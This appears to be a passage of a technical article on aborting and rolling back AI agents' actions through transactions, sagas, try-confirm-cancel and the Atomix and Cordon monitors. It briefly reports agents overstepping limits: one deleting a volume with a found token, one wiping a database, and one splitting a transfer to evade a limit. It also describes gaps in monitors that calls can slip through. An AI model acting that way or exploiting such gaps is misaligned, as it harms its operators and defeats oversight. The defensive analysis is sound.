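In what Microsoft calls choreography, each service triggers the next by publishing an event, and no central program runs the saga. If a risk score crossed its threshold, there would be no obvious place to send an abort. In orchestration, one program calls each service in turn, tracks the completed steps and runs the compensations. That program adds a point of failure, but orchestration seems clearly the better design for stopping an agent.

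### Compensations that fail

The ledger can always release a reservation, but the bank may refuse to cancel a transfer order it has accepted, and a refund depends on whoever received the money. If the account number was changed for an innocent reason, the supplier will probably return the payment, though there was no need to stop it. If the risk score was right and a criminal changed the number, the company badly needs the compensation to work but is unlikely to get the money back.

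Microsoft advises recording how far the compensation has got, making every step safe to repeat, retrying after temporary faults and alerting a person if retries keep failing. This deals with an unreliable network but can't do much about a recipient who won't cooperate. Even ordinary faults can be a serious problem for agents. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) found that at most 7% of tasks ended cleanly under sagas when they injected faults heavily.

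When the reason for stopping is risk, the software should go straight to compensation. For ordinary failures, Microsoft treats compensation as a last resort, and the software should first retry the step or find an alternative. In its example, a traveller has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel, so the software should offer another hotel before cancelling the flights. After a risk alert, retrying the suspicious transfer or sending it by another route would be the wrong response. The software therefore needs to distinguish a step that failed from one that is no longer wanted.

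The blocks also have to let compensations through. A circuit breaker that stops all calls to the payment service would stop refund requests too. The company could exempt compensations from the breaker, but it should probably do so only for recorded payments, since a manipulated agent could otherwise label a new payment as a refund.

### The pivot step

Many sagas reach a point where finishing is safer than going back. Microsoft calls the step that marks this point the pivot. The steps before the pivot have compensations, while those after it must be safe to repeat so that the software can retry them until they succeed.

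In the example, the transfer becomes the pivot when the supplier's bank accepts it, at the latest. If the score crosses the threshold after that, cancelling the reservation would make the ledger show $4,800 as available when the money had gone. The software should instead finish the bookkeeping and record the payment. A person can then ask for the money back as a separate task.

Under Microsoft's rule, every step after the pivot must be completed. That makes sense after a crash, but it needs some judgement after a risk alert. An email announcing the payment may help if it goes to an address the supplier has used for years, since the supplier can reply that it never changed its account. If the address changed along with the account number, the thief only learns from the email that the money is on its way.

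The pivot should therefore come as late as possible. Microsoft recommends taking irreversible steps only after all the critical checks have succeeded. For this payment, the slow lookup should finish before the agent orders the transfer. The email promising payment is hard to take back and can easily wait, so it should be sent after the transfer.

### Try-confirm-cancel

In a third method, each service first takes a step that it can easily cancel. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) describes this method for web services, using the example of a trip with two flights on different airlines. In the "try" step, each airline reserves a seat and returns a link and the reservation's expiry time. If both reservations succeed, a coordinator uses the links to confirm them. If the second airline has no seats, the client's software cancels the first reservation. Pardon's company,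 Atomikos, developed the pattern, and Helland wrote about a similar idea called "tentative operations".

Tentative operations are useful for stopping an agent mainly because unconfirmed reservations are cancelled by default. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Tentative Operation* explains that the provider can cancel when it receives a message or under its own rule, usually a time limit. If an operator switches off the agent and its coordinator before any confirmation goes out, every reservation eventually lapses. With two-phase commit, the same action could leave the participants blocked.

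A participant that can cancel on its own may do so just before a confirmation arrives. If one airline has already confirmed and the other reservation has just expired, the traveller has only half a trip. Pardon and Pautasso's coordinator then reports a conflict and lists the reservations it was able to confirm, and a person has to sort it out. If all the reservations expired, it reports that nothing was found, and the outcome is still atomic. The coordinator can reduce the risk of a conflict by refusing to start confirming when any reservation is close to expiring. Since confirmations are safe to repeat, it can also resume after a crash. But if a risk score crosses the threshold after the first reservation is confirmed, it is too late to cancel for free.

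Card payments are an everyday example. Authorising the card is the try step, capturing the money is the confirmation, and releasing the hold is the cancellation. The hold usually lasts 7 days, but according to Stripe, Visa allows only 4 days and 18 hours for an online payment that the seller starts, and several other card brands allow 2 days for payments in person. A seller can also capture part of the amount, which automatically releases the rest.

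Stripe is testing a feature that captures a payment automatically about six hours before the hold expires. This protects sellers who forget to collect, but if an operator stops a seller's agent and does nothing else, the agent's holds will turn into charges instead of expiring. Anyone relying on expiry to abort an agent's work would need to leave this feature off.

Card holds don't help in the example, because the agent works for the buyer and only the seller can capture or release a hold. The ledger and the outbox can support try-confirm-cancel, but an ordinary bank transfer may not. The company could keep the transfer order in its own queue and treat that as the try step. It could then abort without contacting the bank, but a queued order, unlike a real reservation, doesn't guarantee that the transfer will succeed. The coordinator should therefore send the transfer first and confirm the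 ledger entry and the email only after the bank accepts. If the bank's reply gets lost, the company still has to find out whether the transfer was accepted before confirming either one.

The table below applies each protocol to the payment, assuming every service supports that protocol. For two-phase commit and try-confirm-cancel, "after the transfer" means after the bank has prepared or reserved the money, since the bank would not have sent it yet under either protocol.

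| | Abort after the budget reservation | Abort after the transfer | Abort after the email | What each service must support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Nothing remains | Nothing remains; the bank frees the money it set aside | Nothing remains, since the email is still in the outbox; if the coordinator fails after all the yes votes, everything stays frozen | Preparing without finishing, a log that survives crashes, and waiting for the coordinator's decision |
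| Saga | A reservation and its reversal in the ledger, plus any decisions people made in between | The same, plus possible fees, and the missing $4,800 if the bank or recipient refuses to return it | The same, plus an email that the supplier may have read and a correction | Committing its own step at once, and a compensation that is safe to repeat |
| Try-confirm-cancel | Nothing remains once the reservation is cancelled or expires | Nothing remains once the bank's hold is cancelled or expires | Nothing remains if no confirmation has gone out; otherwise some steps may be final and others cancelled | A temporary reservation with a time limit, a cancellation, and a confirmation that is safe to repeat |

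## Atomix: holding back effects until a transaction may settle

Two-phase commit and try-confirm-cancel both need every service to be able to prepare a step without finishing it, which many of the services an agent calls can't do. Atomix, a research prototype from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Aarhus University and EPFL, works with existing tools without modifying them. It runs between the agent and its tools, delays the calls that can wait and records how to undo the ones that can't. It settles the whole group of calls, making them final, only when no unfinished earlier work could still interfere.

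### From a tool call to a commit

Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that a developer writes once. When the agent makes a call, the adapter works out which resources the call will read or change, such as a file or one customer's record at Stripe. It also supplies an idempotency key and puts the call's effect in one of four classes, which determine what Atomix does next:

- A bufferable effect can wait, as when the agent writes to a local file. Atomix doesn't run the call yet and tells the agent that the effect is staged.
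- A reversible effect happens at once, and Atomix records the compensation.
- An effect that is reversible with cost also happens at once, but undoing it means paying a fee or some other penalty.
- An irreversible effect, such as an email or a financial transfer, has to wait. Atomix holds the call at the adapter and tells the agent that it is in a queue.

Atomix treats emails the way Gray treated real actions. Gray also defined a class of protected actions, which the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts. Atomix's reversible class is looser because other people can see the effects before the transaction commits.

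Every call also gets an epoch, a number that fixes its place in the order of events. Related calls join the same transaction. Once all of a transaction's calls have arrived, Atomix seals it, which freezes the list of resources it touches. If a call arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.

A sealed transaction waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished. Atomix then checks that nothing the transaction read has since changed, and runs the pre-commit hook, where developers can add their own check. If the transaction passes, Atomix runs the held calls in the order the agent made them and treats the effects that have already happened as final.

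### The commit rule

Mohammadi and colleagues express the waiting condition as a rule. A transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T touches.

Here e(T) is the transaction's epoch, the highest epoch of any read or effect in it. The frontier of a resource is a number that starts at 0 and never falls. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agents' workflow, may raise frontier(r) to n only after every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below n has committed or aborted. When the rule holds, every earlier transaction on any of T's resources has finished.

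Suppose a transaction with epoch 12 uses a hotel account and a shared travel budget, while another agent's transaction, with epoch 11, is still using the budget. The hotel's frontier is 12, but the budget's is still 11, so the epoch 12 transaction waits. Once the epoch 11 transaction finishes, the orchestrator can raise the budget's frontier to 12. A transaction waits only for those with lower epochs, so it never waits for itself, and work on unrelated resources continues.

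Atomix takes the idea of frontiers from software that processes continuous streams of data and applies it to tool calls. *Timestamp tokens* (2022) defines frontiers in such software as lower bounds on the timestamps that one part of a program may still receive.

A transaction can still be unsafe to commit after waiting, because data it read may have changed. If the earlier transaction spent part of the budget, the later one may have chosen a hotel using the old balance. Atomix therefore gives each resource a version number that rises with every committed write. If the number has changed since the transaction read the resource, Atomix aborts the transaction and schedules a retry. The version number rises only for writes that Atomix itself commits, so in the invoice example, the check would catch a new account number only if that change had also gone through Atomix.

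### A trip without a flight

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and sends a confirmation email. Gray had used a travel agent as an example of what simple transactions can't handle, because the airline and the hotel each treat a booking as a finished transaction.

Suppose the agent saves an itinerary to a local file, reserves the hotel, rents the car, prepares the email and only then asks for the flight. The airline has no seats. Atomix aborts the transaction and works backwards through the effects:

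| Effect | Class | State when the flight fails | What the abort does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | Irreversible | Held, not sent | Drops the call |
| Car rental | Reversible with cost | Booked | Cancels it and pays any fee |
| Hotel room | Reversible | Booked | Cancels it |
| Itinerary file | Bufferable | Not written | Discards the staged write |

The traveller never gets a misleading email, but the hotel is one room short for a while and may turn someone away, a weakness sagas share.

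A cancellation can also fail. Atomix tries it up to three times, then logs the problem for a person to handle. Gray suggested a similar last resort, a compensation that sends a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". In a test where compensations failed 30% of the time, 557 of 600 transactions ended with no leftover effects, and Atomix correctly flagged the other 43. A similar run with flagging switched off wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

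Recovery is harder when the airline's reply gets lost. The airline may have issued a ticket that Atomix has no record of, and Mohammadi and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. If Atomix detects such a booking, it reports the booking as unresolved. Most of the idempotency keys they list for their adapters include the epoch, which changes when Atomix retries a transaction. A flight adapter built that way could buy a second ticket, so its key should depend on the trip instead.

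Andreakis (2026) proved in *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* that improving the sender's records can't solve this. The proof constructs two situations after a crash in which the sender's records are identical, but the receiver has accepted the request in only one. Any recovery rule that reads only those records must do the same thing in both situations, so it either repeats an effect in one or leaves an effect undone in the other. Recovery works if the receiver offers a complete and current record of what it has accepted, and if no old request can still arrive after the sender has read that record. For the trip, Atomix would need a reliable way to look up bookings at the airline.

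If the only ticket available is non-refundable, the adapter should class the purchase as irreversible, and Atomix will hold it until commit. The agent then gets a notice that the purchase is queued, but no booking reference to put in the confirmation email. Holding calls back works best when the agent doesn't need their results for its next step.

### Attaching a risk check

Atomix does not judge whether a transaction is a good idea. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 invalid transactions, it committed all of them. With a check installed in the pre-commit hook, it committed none. This mainly shows that Atomix does not commit transactions the check rejects. The test gives no false-positive rate, because it included no valid transactions. The company using Atomix has to supply the risk score, the threshold and any compliance rules. Judging a whole task is a separate problem, and *Cordon*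 (Dong, 2026) addresses it by validating the combined steps before releasing any effects.

The hook suits the $4,800 payment because Atomix holds back all three effects: the ledger entry, which can be bufferable, and the bank transfer and email, which are irreversible. If the slow lookup finishes inside the hook and the score crosses the threshold, Atomix discards all three before anything reaches the bank or the supplier. Unlike a stale read, a veto doesn't schedule a retry, which is right for a payment that is no longer wanted. The developer should make the hook return a veto when the risk service doesn't respond, so that the system fails closed.

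The hook is less useful for reversible effects because they have already happened when it runs. Vetoing the trip would mean cancelling the hotel and car and perhaps paying a fee. If a single call is dangerous enough to need a check, the check should run before the call, or the adapter should class the effect as irreversible so that Atomix holds it.

A check can also go out of date after the transaction passes it but before the effects become final. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, give the example of an agent that orders supplies because a vendor holds a certificate. The file stays the same, but the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is working. Their design records what the agent relied on, including policies and approvals, and protects those records from change until the database commits. A prototype handled all 28 test sequences correctly and added an average of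 3.22 milliseconds per commit. He and Yu suggest that Atomix could run their check in its hook, provided the adapters supplied the necessary records. A few milliseconds is a negligible delay for a payment, but the design protects only the inputs that somebody has registered.

### Recovery from faults

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with seven alternatives, which they wrote to imitate the mechanisms of existing systems. The main test used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent. A program made each tool call fail with 30% probability, sometimes after the tool had acted.

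Atomix completed 17 of 30 runs cleanly (57%). Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved copy of the workflow's state and reruns the steps, completed 16 (53%). The other six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. With no faults, Atomix completed 6 of 10 runs, so its result at the higher fault rate was probably close to the best this agent could do.

A 30% fault rate is a stress test, since Mohammadi and colleagues put ordinary rates at 1–10%. At 10%, Atomix completed 73% of the runs, checkpoint replay 63%, and an agent with no protection 27%. In a larger comparison, with 114 runs per method, Atomix completed 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, a smaller gap that could easily be chance. When the faults came in bursts of three, the agent with no protection completed 60%, not far behind Atomix's 67%.

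The other methods also don't score so low on every kind of task. On WebArena's browser tasks, a method that combines locks, a log and rollback completed 48% at the 30% fault rate, against 57% for Atomix. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, it completed 32%, against 37% for Atomix.

Much of Atomix's advantage here seems to come from cleanup and retries, and less of it from the frontiers. In a synthetic version of the test, a copy of Atomix that retried but ignored frontiers did about as well as the full system against four of the five kinds of fault. Under the fifth, duplicate delivery, only 16% of its runs were clean, compared with 100% for the full system.

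### Emails that should not go out

In another experiment, which bears more directly on stopping an agent, each method ran a workflow that mixed reversible steps with messages to a real mail and webhook receiver. The researchers made the workflow abort in five ways: a tool failed, a competing plan won, a read went stale, a pre-commit check rejected the transaction, or time ran out. They ran 100 trials of each type of abort per method, so every method had 500 chances to send a message it should have held back.

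Atomix sent no emails. Sagas sent 400, because a compensation can't unsend an email, and checkpoint replay sent 200. When the researchers deliberately assigned the email the wrong class, Atomix sent 300. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid transactions, so Atomix wasn't blocking every email.

A risk score would normally cause the fourth kind of abort, the veto, and Atomix had no advantage there. Sagas, checkpoint replay and the mislabelled version of Atomix also sent nothing after a veto, and only the agent with no protection sent anything. In the published procedure, a mislabelled email goes out before the hook runs, so the veto in this test presumably came before the send. The result suggests that a company worried only about failed risk checks could get the same protection from a simple guard in front of the email tool. The added complexity of Atomix is justified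 when something else goes wrong while an email is waiting.

Try-confirm-cancel and the method with locks, a log and rollback also sent none of the 500. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that these methods need more code, about 50 lines per tool for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks and rollback, against 17 for an Atomix adapter. But Atomix also needs about 500 lines of shared code, compared with 115 and 168 for the other two. With the prototype's 20 tools, Atomix needs about 840 lines in total, fewer than the 1,115 for try-confirm-cancel but more than the 768 for locks and rollback. Any saving is modest, and line counts are a crude measure of effort.

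### Agents competing for the same order

The frontiers and version numbers matter most when several agents work at once. To test this, the researchers had one agent cancel a shop order while another changed its delivery address. Each agent read the order, paused as if planning, and then wrote its change. With four agents on the same order and no protection, runs averaged about five conflicts, such as an order that was both cancelled and modified. Locking the order only during each call barely helped, because another agent could change it during the pause between the read and the write.

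Atomix produced no conflicts in 100 runs and spent no time waiting for locks. A lock held for the whole workflow was just as safe, but it made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds and delayed them even when they were working on different orders. In a variant of Atomix with one frontier for everything, the delay grew to 2.4 seconds per task with 64 agents.

Optimistic concurrency control, an older database method that checks for changes just before committing, also produced no conflicts and no waiting. It did this by rejecting commits based on outdated data, about three per run when a real model did the planning. Atomix relies on a similar check, and conflicts returned to nearly five per run when the researchers removed its test for stale reads.

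A final test combined competing agents, faults and irreversible confirmations. The table gives the share of runs with no conflicts, stale writes, leaked confirmations or duplicates, alongside the earlier results.

| Method | Clean success on τ-bench, 30% faults | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
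| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 7% | Not measured | 62% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

In the combined test, Atomix was statistically tied with try-confirm-cancel, optimistic concurrency control and a whole-workflow lock, which scored 62%. In a smaller version with a real model planning and 10% faults, try-confirm-cancel scored slightly higher than Atomix, at 93% against 90%. Atomix is the only method near the top of every column, so it is a good choice for a system that faces all these problems together. A team with one agent and a few well-understood tools could probably use something simpler.

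### Wrong labels and missed calls

Atomix accepts whatever its adapters report. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 200 trials of each kind of deliberate error. When an adapter listed too few resources, Atomix let through 66 conflicts. When the effect class was wrong, 17 irreversible effects leaked. When a compensation was missing, 35 leaked, though Atomix did raise an alert. Listing too many resources only added waiting. A developer who is unsure should therefore list more resources and class the effect as irreversible.

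Even with an accurate list, a system can miss a conflict if one resource has two names, such as two paths to the same file. In a test, comparing names letter by letter missed 12 of 28 conflicts, while Atomix's method of converting names to a standard form missed none.

Atomix can't detect calls that don't go through an adapter. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume by contacting Railway with a token it had found, so an adapter around an official Railway tool wouldn't have detected the call. An adapter on the agent's command line might have held the request, but only if it could identify the command as a deletion. An agent running under Atomix therefore still needs narrow permissions.

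The orchestrator can also undermine the commit rule by raising a frontier too early. The published procedure is supposed to fail closed in that case, but when the researchers raised the frontier early, all 200 transactions committed out of order. When they never raised it, all 200 waited indefinitely. An agent that hangs can also block everyone else using its resource, so the orchestrator has to set time limits.

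The prototype is a Python library of about 2,000 lines that runs in a single process. Running it across several machines would need a shared store for the frontiers and a replicated log of effects, neither of which exists yet. In crash tests on one machine, the prototype never repeated an effect and lost effects only when the crash came before the tool had run. Those tests used a local database to detect repeats, and Andreakis's proof suggests the result won't extend to a remote service that keeps no readable record.

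### Two irreversible effects

A transaction may contain two irreversible effects at different services, like the bank transfer and the email. Atomix can hold both back until the transaction commits, but then it has to release them one after the other. If the transfer goes through and the mail service then rejects the email, the transaction is only partly committed. Reversing the order could leave the email sent without the transfer, and sending both at once doesn't help because either can still fail alone.

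Older transaction software has the same limit. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. The Resource Manager* explains that services without a "prepare" step act as soon as they are told to and can't undo their work if a later service fails. A transaction can handle one such service. According to IBM's *Using one-phase and two-phase commit resources in the same transaction*, the coordinator first prepares all the services that support it, then calls the one that doesn't, and commits or rolls back the rest depending on whether that call succeeds. With two such services, the first can't be undone if the second fails. Red Hat's software refuses a second one by default and, if a developer overrides this, logs a warning that the arrangement is unsafe.

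*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) states that no local protocol can make an irreversible action atomic with an unrelated remote system. Mohammadi and colleagues agree that only the services can remove this limit, by supporting two-phase commit or try-confirm-cancel. When a release keeps failing, Atomix retries it a fixed number of times, then stops and records which effects happened and which didn't.

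A developer can still make a partial commit less harmful by having the agent request the transfer before the email, because Atomix releases effects in the order the agent requested them. The hook runs only once, before the first release, so it won't stop the email if the score crosses the threshold after the transfer. Putting the email in a separate transaction gives it its own check.

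## Cordon: checking a whole task before anything is released

Atomix holds effects back but leaves the decision to release them to someone else. Cordon, a research prototype published in June 2026 by a group from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company AetherHeart Tech, includes rules for that decision. It treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction and checks how the steps fit together before releasing any of them. Cordon looks for harm that builds up within one agent's task, while Atomix mainly orders the work of competing agents.

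### Steps that break a rule only together

Dong and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for the cause of an outage. It reads the application's logs, runs commands that summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. The logs contain an API key. Reading logs is necessary, the commands are routine and the team expects a message, so a guard that checks one call at a time has no grounds to block any of these steps. But if the key passes from the logs through the summary into the message, everyone in the channel can read it. A filter that scans outgoing messages for the key would catch an exact copy, but could miss one that a command had encoded.

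Payments can go wrong in the same way. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. In one example, an agent that needed to move $2,000 sent two transfers of $1,000. The same model had refused when given the same prompt but no tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, putting the trip €100 over budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

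Dong and colleagues express the difficulty formally. Let H be the full history of a task and π_M(H) the part that a guard M can observe. Suppose H breaks a rule and another history, H′, doesn't. If π_M(H) = π_M(H′), the guard can't reliably decide which effect to allow. For example, a guard that checks single calls can't tell whether a $1,000 transfer is a complete payment or half of a banned one. It has to treat both alike, so it makes either a false positive or a false negative. A better risk score computed from the same information won't help.

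### From shadow copy to commit

Cordon intercepts each tool call just before the agent's software runs it. In the outage example, the agent's four steps would go like this:

1. The agent reads the logs. Reading changes nothing, so the call runs at once. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. A command summarises the logs. Cordon runs it in a sandbox, on a copy of the agent's files, and records that the summary came from the logs.
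3. The agent writes its note. The note goes into a shadow copy, a version of the files that only this task can see. If the agent reads the note again, it gets the new text, although the real files haven't changed.
4. The agent sends the Slack message. Cordon puts it in an outbox, together with its destination, an idempotency key and a record of the results it came from.

Cordon now has a graph that links the logs to the summary and the summary to the message. It checks the graph, the staged changes and the outbox together against nine rules. One rule forbids any path from a secret, or anything derived from one, to an unauthorised destination outside the system. Another forbids using untrusted input to justify a change to a sensitive file. If nobody has authorised the channel to receive secrets, Cordon aborts the transaction, which cancels the message, discards the note and leaves a record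 for auditors.

The condition for committing a transaction T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T may commit only if it passes the check under the constraints C_t, all its external effects E are still waiting, and Cordon can still undo its local writes W and deletes D. The constraints are the user's current wishes, the agent's current authority, and the system's policy. Because Cordon uses the constraints in force at the time of commit, a company can still stop a waiting Slack message by withdrawing the agent's permission to use Slack halfway through the task.

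Cordon's conditions are necessary for release but not sufficient, so a company could add a risk score as a further condition. Cordon uses fixed rules and simple thresholds, such as a limit on how many files a task may delete. Another system, DreamGuard, learns a score for risk that accumulates over a task.

Only the local part of a commit is atomic. Cordon moves the staged files into the real workspace together, then releases the outgoing actions, so one of two messages to different services can still be sent without the other, as with Atomix. Trofimov and Novikov compared the stated designs of several such systems but did not test them. They conclude that Cordon cleans up after aborted tasks but only partly protects against duplicated effects, because it relies on tools to recognise repeated requests.

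The graph is probably least reliable where the language model writes something itself. Software can record what the model has read, but not which parts of it influenced a particular sentence. The cautious choice is to assume that all of it did. A message such as "the payment service ran out of memory at 02:14" would then count as derived from the key, and Cordon would block it or ask a person, although it reveals nothing about the key. A graph that assumed less influence would let more harmless messages through, but might fail to track the key.

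### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind this design before language-model agents existed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can respond only by halting it. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules that say some bad thing never happens. When a run breaks a safety property, there is a definite point after which nothing the program does could put it right. If P(σ) means that the run σ obeys the rule, then

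¬P(σ) ⇒ some finite beginning σ′ of σ has ¬P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether a read has happened. After a read, the monitor halts the program at its first attempt to send.

That simple monitor would have caught the agent in the outage example. A monitor needs memory to spot a violation spread over several steps, but it doesn't need to hold anything back. However, by the time this monitor halts the agent, the note is already among the real files, so the task is left half done. The rule is also far too strict, since it blocks every message that follows a file read.

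Some excess strictness is unavoidable. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happens. Schneider concluded that monitors can't enforce information-flow rules exactly and have to enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. Cordon's graph allows a much less strict rule than "no messages after a read", but that rule is still a stricter approximation of the intended one.

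Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor two more powers, suppressing actions and inserting them. The monitor can hold back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had gone through, then insert them later if the whole sequence turns out to be valid. They compare this to how databases store intended changes until a transaction commits.

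*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives an example of a rule that needs these powers. In a simple market, anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples. A buyer who takes three apples breaks the rule at that moment, but can repair the violation by paying for three. A monitor that can only halt must either stop the buyer at once, which would also stop honest customers who were about to pay, or wait and risk the buyer leaving with the apples. The more powerful monitor suppresses the taking and waits for the next action. If the buyer pays for three apples, the monitor releases both actions together. If the buyer does anything else, it issues a warning and aborts the transaction, and the buyer gets no apples.

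Ligatti and colleagues call the larger class of enforceable rules infinite renewal properties. For such a rule, a run σ that never ends is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid:

P(σ) ⇔ the set {σ′ : σ′ is a finite beginning of σ and P(σ′)} is infinite.

A valid run may break the rule for a while, as long as it keeps returning to a state that obeys the rule, as the market does after each sale. Rules that require whole transactions fit this pattern. A system that can only refuse an agent's next call can't enforce such rules without also stopping some valid transactions, however accurate its risk score is.

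### Forty-five risky workflows

To test Cordon, Dong and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, combining nine categories of existing defence with five risks: writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through a command, sending out a secret, using a command to send out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45 workflows. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it only afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it before commit in all 45.

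Two of the published cases suggest that the graph was only part of the reason. In one, the agent read a setup note while investigating a checkout fault, then ran a routine-looking helper command that secretly added data to the settings for remote logins. In the other, a cleanup command deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work. In both cases a single command would have done the damage. Cordon caught them by staging each command's changes and inspecting them before they reached the real files.

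The command that wiped Lemkin's database at Replit also looked routine but contained destructive instructions. Cordon's shadow copy covers files, not remote databases. Its sandbox blocks commands from using the network by default, which would probably have stopped both that command and the deletion request at PocketOS. But if the owner had allowed the connection so that the agent could do its work, the tables would probably still have been lost.

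The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because Cordon's developers also built the test. Cordon's nine rules also define what counts as a violation in tests of this kind. The score of 45 out of 45 therefore shows that the prototype applies its rules correctly to these workflows, but it is little evidence about harms that the rules leave out. The developers also seem to have tested each category of defence alone, on only the five workflows in its own category. Combining several categories might have stopped more than 14.

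The set also contained no harmless counterparts, such as the same outage with no key in the logs, so a system that blocked every task would also have scored 45. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, evaluates a test by comparing its verdicts with those of experts who read the full record of each run. Outside experts could check Cordon's verdicts the same way, preferably on a set that includes harmless workflows.

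Dong and colleagues tested ordinary tasks separately. On part of τ-bench, the customer-service test also used for Atomix, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference of one task in forty. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it completed every task both with and without Cordon. Cordon evidently doesn't interfere with ordinary tasks, but these may rarely come close to breaking one of its rules, so its false-positive rate on borderline tasks is still unknown.

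Better evidence for the general approach comes from a different system, EffectMatch, tested in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). EffectMatch compares the lasting changes from a task with the changes the application approved, and allows a commit only if they match. On 206 public business tasks, it preserved every clean run and prevented every incorrect commit tested. These results suggest that checking the combined result of a task needn't disrupt harmless work, though they don't validate Cordon's particular rules.

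### Approvals, delays and rollback

Cordon can ask a person to approve a risky action instead of aborting the task. An approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time, so permission to post one message doesn't become permission to post others. Dong and colleagues ran the 45 workflows with approvals always granted, always refused, and mixed:

| | Approval requests | Mean time per task, including waits |
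|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 25.55 seconds |
| Always approve | 45 | 31.35 seconds |
| Always reject | 36 | 23.64 seconds |
| Mixed | 40 | 31.12 seconds |

About one request per task is a light burden when every task is dangerous. How often Cordon interrupts harmless tasks matters more to a company, but the published counts cover only risky tasks.

Excluding waits for approval, Cordon's runs were about a quarter shorter than unprotected ones. The waits in the always-approve runs therefore averaged about 12 or 13 seconds per task, and a busy engineer would often take longer. The time saved came largely from cutting dangerous runs short, so Cordon probably won't speed up harmless tasks. Its bookkeeping took 22–23% of the running time.

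In 15 trials based on five failed tasks, Cordon undid staged work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes and let the agent resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command took 10.99 milliseconds, left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the agent to resume. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials, failing where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

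Rollback is fast because Cordon copies the workspace before each command, apart from some bulky folders. This copying means a large project will start more slowly. When Dong and colleagues timed the whole sequence, including the failed step and the check afterwards, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and Git's restore took 100. Either delay is trivial for most agents, and Cordon's more complete cleanup seems well worth the extra time.

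### A broader definition of a transaction

In August 2026, *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposed using transactions to make an agent's answers more accurate as well as to contain its effects. It defines an agentic transaction as a limited sequence of steps toward a task, where each step consists of the model's input, the action it takes and the feedback it receives. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the system's rules. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for its effects so that no invalid ones remain. No system can guarantee this for an irreversible effect, which is why Cordon's condition requires external effects to be still waiting at commit.

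Sun and colleagues built a system in which each transaction is smaller than a task. The agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result, then either commits that cycle or retries it, up to twice. One check compares a small model's confidence in the code with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence makes too little difference, the system assumes the code is poorly supported and retries the cycle. On 104 data-science tasks, the system scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code running on the same model.

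That is a good result for data analysis, where a wrong answer can be discarded, but the tasks didn't test dangerous outside effects. For payments, the two $1,000 transfers could pass in different cycles if each cycle commits separately, and an automatic retry is the wrong response to a risk alert.

### When the agent needs a real reply

Like Atomix, Cordon can hold an action back only while the agent can continue without its result. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the answer, observe what the program does with it, and then block the email. In conference slides, Ligatti and Reddy point out that even a two-line program that reads an input and prints it doesn't fit the earlier theory, which assumes that programs never wait for results.

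*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) proposes a model in which every action must return a result before the program continues, which is how most agents use tools. A monitor in this model is weaker than one that can postpone its decisions indefinitely, but stronger than one that can only halt the program. The paper found that such monitors can enforce all safety policies and some others.

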